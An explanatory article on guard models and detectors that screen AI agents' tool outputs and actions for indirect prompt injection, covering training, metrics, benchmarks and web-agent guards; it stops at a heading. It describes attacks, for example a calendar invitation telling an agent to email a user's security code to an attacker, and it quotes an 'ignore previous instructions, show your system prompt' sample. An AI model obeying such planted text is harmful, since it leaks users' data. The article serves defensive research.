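# Guard models that screen each step of an AI agent's work: unseen domains, unseen attacks and false alarms

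## What is a guard model, and what does it check at each step of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a user's task by calling tools, such as a calendar, an email search or a payment service, and reading what they return. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write instructions into an email or web page. A guard model, or guard, is a separate model that judges whether a step of the agent's work is safe and raises an alarm if it is not. Guards are already in commercial use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two that screen the work of the company's coding agent, and Microsoft offers guards in preview to customers who build agents on its Foundry platform.

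### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent, "How many appointments do I have today?" The language model can't answer from the request alone, so it produces a tool call, which consists of the calendar tool's name and an argument, the date. Software runs the call, and the calendar returns the day's entries as text, which is called an observation. The model takes the request and the observation as input and produces the next action, which may be another tool call or, here, the answer. Harder tasks take more rounds. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes test tasks that need as many as 18 tool calls. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and observations on one task.

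*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), which uses the same appointments question, puts the loop into a formula. Write *M* for the language model, *u* for the user's request, *c* for a tool call and *o* for the observation that comes back. The next call is then

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*u*, (*c*₁, *o*₁), …, (*c*ₜ, *o*ₜ)).

Every observation so far is an input to the next decision, and this is where the trouble starts.

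One of the day's entries might be an invitation from outside the user's company. The sender writes the invitation's description and could use it to tell the assistant to email the user's Facebook security code to an outside address, an attacker's goal that AgentDojo includes in its tests. The user did not write this instruction and may never see it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request. As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. If the model follows the instruction, its next action will be to email the code to the attacker.

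This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in content the agent reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. It is called indirect because the attacker is not the person typing to the model. It also differs from a jailbreak, which tries to get a model past its safety training. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) stress in *PromptShield* that an injection need not ask for anything the model would normally refuse. An assistant may routinely send emails, for example, but it shouldn't send one because a third party planted the request.

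In the threat model of *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the attacker controls part of the data that a tool returns, such as an email body, a product review or a table cell, but cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the guard. Some planted instructions are meant to trigger a consequential action such as a payment, others to make the agent do a pointless unrelated task, and others only to change how the agent answers the user's own question.

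### Why use a separate model?

The main attraction of such guards is that they work with an existing model without any retraining, which is why Jacob and colleagues call them "plug-and-play". This matters to the many businesses that rent their language model from another company and cannot retrain it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) also argue in *WebAgentGuard* that an agent focused on finishing its task tends to follow instructions rather than check them, whereas a guard does not have to finish the task. A guard can also be much smaller than the agent, small enough to complete its check while the agent is still working out its next action.

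The two main alternatives to a guard change the system itself. One, used by StruQ and SecAlign, trains the agent's model to ignore planted instructions. The other, used by CaMeL, keeps untrusted data away from the component that plans the agent's actions. A guard is easier to add than either, but it can stop only the attacks it recognises, which depend on its training.

### Where a guard can sit

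A guard can check **the observation before the agent reads it**. In the appointments example, the guard receives the calendar's reply first. Guards in this position are often detectors, which score how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. If the detector catches the planted sentence and the software removes it, the agent never reads it. The weakness is that many detectors receive only the text, without the user's request or the action the agent would have taken next.

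**A guard can check a proposed action before it runs.** Once the agent has produced a tool call, the guard decides whether to allow it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the guard's input as the candidate action, the history of earlier actions and observations, the user's request and, where available, the description of the tools. In the example, the guard would see an email sending a security code to an outside address, in a task that was about counting appointments. That mismatch is visible even if the attacker worded the invitation innocently.

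A guard on actions therefore judges the agent's behaviour, while a detector checks whether an injection is present. The guard in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent's behaviour is unsafe. An agent that reads the planted sentence, ignores it and counts the appointments has acted safely, but a detector is still right to flag the calendar reply because it contains the injection. For this reason, scores for the two kinds of guard are not interchangeable.

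Designers of a guard on actions must choose how much it sees. Mou and colleagues' guard reads the observations and looks for a link between them and the proposed action. Anthropic's action classifier instead receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without tool outputs or the agent's own prose. Neither hostile text in tool outputs nor the agent's justifications for its next action can then directly reach the classifier. But the classifier also lacks context it may need. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

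A guard can also read the whole trajectory after the task has ended. By then it can't prevent an action, but it has all the evidence and can identify the step where things went wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained a single guard both to check actions in advance and to audit completed trajectories. When agents delegate work to other agents, auditing a finished log can still catch a problem before the results are used. Anthropic, for example, checks a helper agent's full action history before the helper's results go back to the agent that assigned the work.

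Real systems combine these positions. The guard of Chen and colleagues reads each web page, as a screenshot and as text, at the same time as the agent, but its verdict controls the agent's next action. The agent may therefore read a planted instruction but cannot act on it without the guard's approval. Anthropic screens both observations and actions. To succeed, an injection must get past a probe on the text and then lead the agent to an action that passes a second classifier, which is not given the text. Microsoft lets customers place checks on the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output.

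### What happens after an alarm

The guard supplies a verdict, and the software around it has to do something with that verdict. Published systems use four main responses:

- **Drop the text.** The agent continues without the flagged observation.
- **Stop the task.** The detector that comes with AgentDojo as a baseline defence aborts the agent as soon as it flags any tool output.
- **Ask a person.** In the design of Chen and colleagues, the user may approve the blocked action; without approval the task ends.
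- **Return feedback to the agent.** Mou and colleagues send the guard's analysis back to the agent before the action runs, so that the agent can choose another. They offer this as a replacement for "detect-and-abort", which in their view breaks off too many legitimate tasks.

Some variants are gentler or more targeted. Anthropic's probe on tool outputs leaves the suspicious text in place and adds a warning to it. The tool-result-parsing defence cleans each observation and passes on the rest. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) predicts which tools the agent is likely to use next, compares the proposed call with that prediction and, if the two differ, finds and removes the content that caused the deviation.

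A guard's response can also escalate after repeated refusals. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and turns to a human, or ends the process if no human is available. After a mistaken alarm, that agent usually has to retry once, whereas Liu assumes that the user loses the whole task when the policy is to drop text or halt.

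### How to count a guard's mistakes

Most detectors return a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. In an invented example, one detector screens 1,000 tool outputs at two thresholds. Of these outputs, 100 contain an injection and 900 are harmless.

| Threshold | Injected, flagged | Injected, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
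| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of injected outputs that the detector flags. It is 90% at the lower threshold and 60% at the higher one. Some authors report its complement, the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags, each of which is a false alarm. It falls from 45 of 900 (5%) at the lower threshold to 9 of 900 (1%) at the higher one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it rises from 90 of 135 (67%) to 60 of 69 (87%). Raising the threshold therefore removes 36 false alarms but lets 30 more attacks through.

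Two other common measures combine the errors into one number. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the detector judges correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy can mislead. It rises from 94.5% to 95.1% between the two rows, although the detector misses four times as many attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would still be 90% accurate.

The table also overstates the precision to expect in practice, because a tenth of its outputs are attacks. Jacob and colleagues emphasise that harmless traffic vastly outweighs injections in real use. Suppose that only one output in 1,000 contains an injection and that the error rates are those of the second row. For every 1,000 outputs, the detector will catch 0.6 attacks on average and raise about ten false alarms, so only about one alarm in 18 will be real. Precision falls this far even though recall and FPR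 are unchanged, and the main remedy is a very low FPR.

Studies throughout this field therefore report recall at 1% FPR, which is the recall when the operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags one harmless item in a hundred. For the invented detector it is 60%. To find the threshold, Jacob and colleagues score a labelled set of examples, compute recall and FPR across a range of thresholds, and interpolate to the one that comes closest to the target FPR. They concede that they did this on their test data and should have used a separate set. Liu also picks the threshold on the evaluation data and notes that this favours the detectors. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance and may end up with a different FPR.

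AUROC, by contrast, does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also equals the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. Joining the two rows of the table to the corners of that graph with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94, even though the detector misses 40% of attacks at 1% FPR. This is because 0.90 of the 0.94 lies at false-positive rates above 5%, where few operators would want to run it. Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but low recall at a low FPR. Of the earlier detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, Meta's PromptGuard had the highest AUROC, 0.874, but caught 12.8% of attacks at 1% FPR, while InjecGuard, with an AUROC of 0.765, caught 20.4%.

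### The benchmarks

Four public test collections supply much of the evidence on guards:

- **AgentDojo** simulates an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases that each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal.
- **τ-bench** simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, and has no attacks of its own, so researchers who want to test detectors on it must add them.
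- **BIPIA** places attack strings inside emails, tables and answers to programming questions.
- **InjecAgent** hands a model a single simulated tool output with an attack in it, without asking the model to plan a task.

Testing a detector on any of these as a set of texts gives its recall and FPR. Running a whole agent with the guard attached gives two more measures, utility and attack success rate, which Debenedetti and colleagues compute by inspecting the simulated environment after each run. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Neither measure means much alone, because a guard that blocked every action would reduce both to zero.

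## How is a text classifier trained to spot injected instructions?

Most detectors put a simple classifier on top of an encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into numbers. A developer starts with an encoder already trained on general language, gives it labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, and adjusts it until its scores separate the two. The formulas below describe such a detector and follow those in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), with small changes in notation.

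### From text to a score

Take the calendar reply from the appointments example. A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker at the front. The encoder then produces one vector for each of the *n* tokens:

[*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ] = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the text, *f* is the encoder and each *h* is a vector of several hundred numbers. The encoder computes each vector from the whole text, including later words, so the vector for "send" in "send the code to this address" differs from the one in "HR will send the agenda".

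To judge the text as a whole, the detector needs a single summary vector. Chen, Li and colleagues use *h*₁, the vector of the marker at the front, which comes to represent the whole text during training. Sheltron, a detector from 2026, averages the token vectors instead. A linear layer then turns the summary vector into two numbers called logits:

(*z*₀, *z*₁) = *W*ᵀ*h*₁

*W* is a table of weights with one column for "harmless" and one for "injected", so each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*₁. The last step converts the logits into *p*, the detector's estimated probability that the text contains an injection:

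*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₀)))

Only the difference between the logits affects *p*. If *z*₀ is −1 and *z*₁ is 2, the difference is 3 and *p* is about 0.95.

At first the weights in *W* are random, so *p* means nothing. The developer collects *N* texts with labels *y*, where 1 stands for injected and 0 for harmless, and looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss:

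*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

For an injected text, only the first term in the brackets contributes to the sum, and for a harmless one, only the second. At a score of 0.95, an injected text adds about 0.05 to the sum, but a harmless text adds about 3. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of the linear layer and the encoder to reduce *L*. The slope of one text's loss with respect to *z*₁ is *p* − *y*, so at a score of 0.95 a harmless text pushes that logit down about twenty times as strongly as an injected text pushes it up.

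Developers choose the threshold after training. The usual default is to pick the class with the larger logit, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. NeuralTrust instead chose a threshold for its *prompt guard oss small* that gives a 1% FPR on its validation data, and warns that the rate may differ on other data.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work showing that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident, so a score of 0.95 can mean less than a 95% chance of an attack. Sheltron's developers correct for this by dividing the logit by a constant, called a temperature, which they fit on validation data. A temperature above 1 pulls extreme scores such as 0.95 closer to 0.5. Rescaling does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve recall at 1% FPR.

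Developers can also build a detector from a generative language model. The version that Chen, Li and colleagues describe compares the model's logits for "yes" and "no" as the next word. Generative detectors are usually larger than other kinds. Prismor, the only generative classifier among the fifteen detectors that Liu compared, has 1.5 billion parameters, while each of the others has fewer than 600 million.

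### Long tool outputs

A detector can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The limit is 512 for ten of Liu's fifteen detectors, 1,024 for Sheltron and 2,048 for the other four. Since 512 tokens is less than a page of English, many emails and most web pages exceed that limit.

One option is to truncate the text, so that the detector reads only the start. Liu ran each of the fifteen detectors as its documentation prescribes, which meant truncating long inputs for eleven of them. A detector that truncates its input cannot catch an instruction after the cut-off, however good its training.

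The alternative is to split the text into windows *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, score each one and keep the highest score:

score(*x*) = max(*p*(*w*₁), …, *p*(*w*ₘ))

Averaging scores across segments would let several pages of ordinary text dilute one hostile paragraph. Meta's Prompt Guard models use segments of 512 tokens. Sheltron's windows hold 1,024 tokens and start 768 tokens apart, so neighbouring windows share 256 tokens. This overlap ensures that an injection of up to roughly 250 tokens fits completely inside at least one window, even if it straddles a boundary.

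Truncating a 3,000-token tool output at 512 tokens leaves five-sixths of it unread. Prompt Guard needs six segments to cover it all and Sheltron needs four windows, but each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6% of harmless six-window outputs. Errors in neighbouring windows probably tend to occur together, which would make the real increase smaller.

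### What the training examples look like

The loss function uses one label for each whole text. Annotators don't have to mark which words make a text an attack, so the detector may learn to rely on any feature that helps predict the label.

Early detectors were trained mostly on prompts, meaning text a person might type to a chatbot. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* describes the training data for the first ProtectAI detector as a combination of several datasets of "prompt injections and normal prompts". The detector was 99.99% accurate on its own evaluation set. *Prompt Guard 86M* lists the training data for the first Prompt Guard, which included ordinary web text, user prompts and instructions for language models, and datasets of injections and jailbreaks. Meta added synthetic injections and attacks from its own attempts to defeat earlier versions.

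A tool output often looks quite different from a complete prompt. It may be a list of bank transactions or calendar entries, full of field names and dates, in which the attacker controls a single field. A detector whose training attacks were all complete prompts has not been trained to find one injected sentence inside such a record.

Chen, Li and colleagues built training data closer to the real problem by planting instructions in documents. They took about 19,000 passages from each of two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a dataset of tasks for language models. They left 40% of the passages clean and put an instruction at the start of 15%, in the middle of 30% and at the end of 15%, so that a detector could not rely on position alone. The instructions in their tests had different purposes: phishing, advertising and propaganda. Detectors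 trained this way did well on those tests, while existing open detectors did poorly. However, the documents were still encyclopedia-style prose, not structured tool output.

### From prompt classifiers to agent detectors

Six detectors show how designs have changed since 2023. The sizes and input limits are Liu's figures.

| Detector | Year | Parameters | Input limit (tokens) | What the developer discloses about training data |
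|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 184 million | 512 | Datasets of injections and normal prompts |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 279 million | 512 | Kinds of source only |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 2025 | 279 or 71 million | 512 | Kinds of source only |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 308 million | 2,048 | A script that assembles the data from public datasets |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 308 million | 2,048 | A list of source files, but not the assembled data |
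| Sheltron | 2026 | 68 million | 1,024 | Nothing on its model card |

**DeBERTa classifiers, 2023 to 2025.** ProtectAI v1 and Prompt Guard 1 both build on DeBERTa, Microsoft's family of open-source encoders. ProtectAI v1 has the two classes described above. Prompt Guard 1 has three: benign, jailbreak and injection. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* page illustrates the last two with sample inputs. The jailbreak sample tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and show its system prompt, while the injection sample only asks it to recommend one product over all others. Liu adds the jailbreak and injection probabilities to measure indirect injection.

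The injection class was meant to cover any text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but much harmless text also contains requests. Meta dropped the class because this objective was "too broad to be useful", according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card.

Prompt Guard 2 (2025) has two classes and defines an attack more narrowly than the earlier version. A text counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions to the model, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. This definition is easier to learn, but it excludes some indirect injections. For example, a calendar invitation that asks the assistant to forward a security code, without mentioning earlier instructions, arguably falls outside it.

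Meta also changed the loss. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding a detector for becoming more certain about harmless training examples it already classifies correctly. That can lead the detector to memorise peculiarities of those examples. Meta therefore added a penalty based on a quantity called energy, an idea it took from the paper *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With two logits, the energy of a text is

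*E*(*x*) = −log(exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁))

A large logit for either class makes the energy strongly negative. Suppose a harmless prompt has the logits *z*₀ = 1 and *z*₁ = −1. Its score is 0.12, well below 0.5, and its energy is about −1.1. With logits of 8 and −8, the score would be almost zero and the energy about −8. Cross-entropy alone favours the second pair. Meta's penalty applies to harmless prompts with large negative energy, so it pushes the detector back towards logits like the first pair.

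Meta's model card has no formula for the penalty. The corresponding term in the original paper is max(0, *m* − *E*(*x*))², which penalizes inputs when *E*(*x*) is below a chosen limit *m*. The paper applies this term to unfamiliar data, to stop a classifier from being confident about inputs unlike those it trained on. Meta applies its version to harmless prompts, so that the classifier is highly confident only about texts resembling known attacks.

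Meta credits the new loss with raising recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.2% to 97.5% on a private test of English jailbreaks. However, Meta expanded the training data at the same time, and its model card reports no experiment that separates the effects of the two changes. The test also consisted of direct jailbreaks, not injections in tool outputs.

Meta also modified the tokenizer to make it harder to disguise words with extra spaces or broken-up tokens. It offers a smaller model, 22M, that takes 19 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 92 for the larger model, 86M. The names give the number of parameters in the main part of each network, excluding the large table that stores a vector for every token in the vocabulary.

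Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines the detector with a guard that audits the agent's reasoning and another that checks generated code for security flaws, and does not present the detector as sufficient by itself.

The newest detectors for agents, from 2026, differ mainly in their training data. Horizon-Labs trains its detector on five public datasets with injections planted in documents and tool responses, and removes texts that also occur in its evaluation sets. It publishes the script that assembles the data, so Liu could check for overlap with the benchmarks, which is impossible for most detectors. In his comparison of fifteen detectors, the Horizon-Labs detector had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks.

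Patronus Protect trained its detector, Wolf Defender, on about 50,000 rows of data. *Model Card for Wolf-Defender* lists more than thirty source files, including emails, tool calls and submissions to LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people tried to trick an email assistant. The company also places injections at random positions in long texts and disguises some examples with look-alike letters or encodings. It treats harmless examples the same way, because otherwise the detector could learn that any encoded text is an attack. To reduce false alarms, it adds hard negatives, which are harmless texts that are easy to mistake for attacks, such as documentation about prompt injection.

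One of Wolf Defender's listed training sources is NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that other researchers use to test for false alarms. A good result on NotInject would therefore be weak evidence that Wolf Defender avoids false alarms on other prompts. Patronus Protect also used its own unreleased examples, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the full training set.

Both detectors accept up to 2,048 tokens, as does Auren Research's *Lunaris Guard v3*. Like Wolf Defender, Lunaris Guard starts from the mmBERT family of multilingual encoders. It also has additional outputs for 14 categories of unsafe content.

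Sheltron has the most unusual input, with special tokens before the text that mark its role, trust level and type of source, such as a user message or a tool result. An attacker might put one of these tokens in a web page to make the page look trustworthy, so Sheltron's sample code replaces any reserved token inside the text with the token for unknown words.

The output is also more detailed. One logit indicates whether an attack is present, and 21 more classify how it arrived, what it aims to do and which technique it uses. An operator could use these categories to treat suspected data theft more strictly than a suspected attempt to bypass a content policy.

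Liu tested the effect of the source token by labelling the same harmless tool outputs first as "other" and then as tool results. At the default threshold, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs under the label "other" but only 10.6% under the correct one. On τ-bench, the correct label cut the false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. But with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, recall on AgentDojo was lower with the correct label (20.1%) than with the generic one (30.3%). The token evidently shifts the scores a lot but doesn't reliably help the detector separate attacks from harmless text.

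### Removing sentences instead of whole outputs

An agent can lose an entire tool output because of one flagged sentence. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, includes a comparison in which Prompt Guard 2 checks each tool response, and the software replaces the whole of any flagged response with a notice that it has omitted the data. If the response was a week of calendar entries and only one contained an injection, the agent loses all of them.

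Sentence-level filtering tries to save the rest. The software splits the output into sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the detector scores each sentence separately, and the agent receives

*x*′ = all *s*ᵢ with *p*(*s*ᵢ) < *t*, in their original order

where *t* is the threshold. The detector itself needs no changes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, set up Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard, another DeBERTa classifier, in this way. Short inputs also avoid most problems with the token limit, though the detector has to score many more of them. A false alarm now removes one sentence, which may not matter, or may be the one line the user asked about.

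The main difficulty is that the detector judges each sentence without its neighbours. Injections often run over several sentences. For example, one sentence may dismiss the user's request and another give the new command. If the detector catches only the first, the command still reaches the agent. Chen, Li and colleagues also use the same detector for whole documents and single sentences, although they trained it only on documents.

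*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) proposes SONAR, a method for removing injections that span several sentences. It first identifies the most suspicious sentences as seeds. It then extends each seed to neighbouring sentences that are also incompatible with the user's instruction and removes the whole span. A filler sentence such as "Here is my response:" looks harmless on its own, so SONAR also measures how closely adjacent sentences are related in meaning and removes those closely related to a seed. This risks removing some harmless text too.

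Another option is to train a generative model to copy out the injected instruction. Chen, Li and colleagues do this with a loss that gives extra weight to the instruction's first and last tokens, because the model has to find where it begins and ends. The software then finds the longest stretch of text shared by the model's answer and the document, and deletes it from the document. In their tests, filtering by sentence removed more injections overall, but extraction was better at removing instructions from the end of a document, where attacks worked best.

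## Do guards built for web pages hold up on unseen sites and attacks?

A web agent works through a browser and observes a whole page at each step. It can receive the page as HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page, and as a screenshot. The HTML may hold comments, hidden form fields and invisible text that never appear on screen, while a picture or pop-up may show words that are missing from the extracted text. An attacker can plant an instruction in the HTML, in the screenshot or in both. A guard that reads only text misses words inside an image, and one that receives only screenshots misses everything the browser does not display.

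Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseSafe* that ordinary sites also use hidden text for accessibility and hidden form fields for security tokens. They tested more than twenty models and settings on pages with and without harmless elements of this kind. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of clean pages passed, was about 81% on pages with three such elements and about 90% on pages with none. Only 44 pages had none, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

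Web pages are also long. BrowseSafe's pages run up to 80,000 tokens, more than 150 times what Prompt Guard 2 can process at once. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 22% of the attacks in BrowseSafe's test, but Liu found that it caught more than half of the injections in two agents' tool outputs, with almost no false alarms.

### A guard that runs alongside the agent

Checking a long page takes time, and a task may involve dozens of pages. WebAgentGuard, the guard by Chen and colleagues that reads each page at the same time as the agent, hides this delay behind the agent's own thinking time. Write *e*ₜ for the state of the website, *a*ₜ for the action the agent proposes, *g*ₜ for the guard's verdict (1 to allow, 0 to block) and *h*ₜ for the user's answer after a block (1 to approve). The website then changes according to the rule

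*e*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*e*ₜ, *a*ₜ) if *g*ₜ = 1, or if *g*ₜ = 0 and *h*ₜ = 1; otherwise the task ends.

*T* stands for whatever the action does to the site. Since the action must wait for the guard's verdict, the design avoids adding delay only if the guard finishes before the agent has chosen the action. Chen and colleagues timed their two guards, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, at 2.2 and 3.2 seconds a page, while their agents took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose an action. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) later timed the same guards at about 9 and 10 seconds on other pages, slower than two of the three agents they ran. Their own smaller guard, also called WARD, took about 2.3 seconds, partly because it writes a third as much text before its verdict.

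BrowseSafe's check also runs while the agent plans, but a flagged page does not end the task. The software replaces the page with a notice explaining the block, so the agent can change course.

Some experimental evidence also supports using a separate guard. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models the same prompt-injected pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it.

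### WebAgentGuard: training on invented pages

Chen and colleagues trained WebAgentGuard entirely on synthetic pages. For the clean examples, they had GPT-5 write 20 pages on each of 164 topics, in 230 design styles, with a user instruction to suit each page. To make the attacked versions, they inserted an instruction from Stanford Alpaca at a random point and took a new screenshot. They also stripped styling code, scripts and tag attributes from the HTML, which left mainly the text a visitor would see. The training injections were therefore visible in both the text and the screenshot.

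In the first of two training stages, the guard learned to imitate 1,921 analyses written by GPT-5, each ending in a verdict. The researchers had discarded any analysis that gave away the correct label during the reasoning or reached the wrong verdict.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 3,454 pages. The guard wrote five analyses of each page. An analysis earned a reward of 1 if it kept to the required format and ended in the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the others in its group:

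*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

A positive *A*ᵢ makes that analysis more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If three of the five analyses are right, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right analysis gets +0.8 and each wrong one −1.2. If all five get the same reward, the model has no difference to learn from. This happened when the researchers tried the second stage alone on the 8-billion-parameter model. The model did not keep to the format and got no reward, and its accuracy stayed at 53.2%.

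Most of the benefit came from the first stage. It doubled the larger model's recall on one outside benchmark, VPI-Bench, from 42% to 84%, and reinforcement learning added three more points.

On another 1,000 pages made the same way, the larger guard caught 98.4% of attacks with no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 caught 2.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to Prompt Guard 2, because Alpaca instructions are usually everyday requests, which fall outside its narrow definition of an attack. Prompt Guard 1, which uses a broader definition, caught 93.4%, but its precision implies that it also flagged 81% of the clean pages.

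Chen and colleagues then tested the guards on three attacks devised by other researchers. VPI-Bench plants visible instructions on shopping, booking, news, messaging and email sites. EIA adds material to web forms to extract private data. PopUp covers part of the page with a pop-up window, and the researchers recreated it on popular websites. The larger guard caught 87.6% of the VPI-Bench attacks, 93.7% of the EIA attacks and 90.2% of the pop-ups. The smaller one did about as well on the first two but caught only 70.6% of the pop-ups.

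The VPI-Bench and EIA samples contain no clean pages, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on both. PopUp does have clean pages, and false alarms returned there. The larger guard's accuracy and precision imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean pages. In two misses that the researchers examined, the guard mentioned the injected instruction early in its written analysis but still concluded that the page was clean.

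Chen and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work using WebArena, a set of attack-free tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop and a map service. They report a slight loss of utility, which was larger on the shop, where tasks need longer sequences of actions. Asking the user to confirm once that a flagged page was safe recovered part of the loss.

Cao and colleagues ran the same guard on 802 WebArena tasks across six sites, with three different agents, and found that it interfered more with the agents' work. The larger version flagged between 11.6% and 13.6% of steps, and the agents' completion rates fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, it flagged up to 28% of steps, possibly because forum users often tell each other what to do.

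### WARD: real sites and harmless insertions

WARD comes from an overlapping team and addresses the problem mainly with more and better data. Its main training set has 177,585 samples, 33 times as many as WebAgentGuard's two training stages combined. The samples come from two sources. For the first, an agent carried out tasks on 709 popular websites and recorded the HTML and screenshot at each step. The researchers then added text to these pages in banners, pop-ups, footers, alerts and similar elements. For the second, they built 10 imitation platforms, including email, messaging and social media, and put the text where a stranger could write it, such as in a message, comment or product description. Injections appear in the HTML only, in the screenshot only, or in both.

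The most interesting part of the recipe concerns the clean pages. If only attacked pages contain an added banner, a guard can score well by flagging added banners. WARD's training set therefore includes harmless insertions. A generator model *V* writes the inserted text *p* as follows:

malicious: *p* ~ *V*(*H*₀, *S*₀, *I*, *c*, *ℓ*, *g*)

harmless: *p* ~ *V*(*H*₀, *S*₀, *I*, *c*, *ℓ*)

*H*₀ and *S*₀ are the original HTML and screenshot, *I* is the user's task, *c* is the kind of page element, and *ℓ* is where the text goes (the HTML, the screenshot or both). The malicious version has only one extra input, the attacker's goal *g*. A harmless pop-up and a malicious one can therefore appear in the same place on the same page, so the guard has to tell them apart by content. WebAgentGuard's clean pages had nothing inserted in them.

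Cao and colleagues set aside another 50 websites and 6 imitation platforms for a test set, WARD-Test, with 1,500 attacked and 1,500 clean samples. They also tested on PopUp, EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP. In WASP, the attacks are planted in posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The percentages below are theirs.

| Guard | WARD-Test recall | WARD-Test precision | PopUp recall | EIA recall | VPI-Bench recall | WASP recall |
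|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD (0.8 billion parameters) | 99.6 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WebAgentGuard (8 billion) | 85.2 | 98.5 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| BrowseSafe | 19.4 | 100 | 0 | 94.8 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 9.4 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 97.4 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 95.4 | 100 |

BrowseSafe scored zero on PopUp because it reads only HTML and PopUp's attacks exist only in screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (last row), a general model with no special training for this job, also caught nearly all the attacks in the four outside benchmarks. WARD's perfect recall on them is impressive for a model of its size, but these attacks are not hard for a strong model to spot. Sonnet's weakness was false alarms on WARD-Test, where its precision implies that it flagged about 17% of clean samples, compared with about 1% for WARD.

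WebAgentGuard also flagged only about 1% of the clean samples in WARD-Test. On WebArena, WARD flagged 0.2% to 0.35% of steps, and the agents lost two or three tasks out of 802. So the two guards had the same false-positive rate on the benchmark's clean pages, but their rates differed by a factor of 30 or more during ordinary browsing, where a single alarm can end a task.

The harmless insertions are a plausible reason for WARD's advantage, but the evidence is indirect. WARD was also trained on far more data and real websites, and when Cao and colleagues removed parts of the training, they measured only how well the guard resisted attacks, not how often it raised false alarms.

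Later training stages add attacks aimed at the guard itself and attacks that adapt to its verdicts.

### BrowseSafe and injections found in the wild

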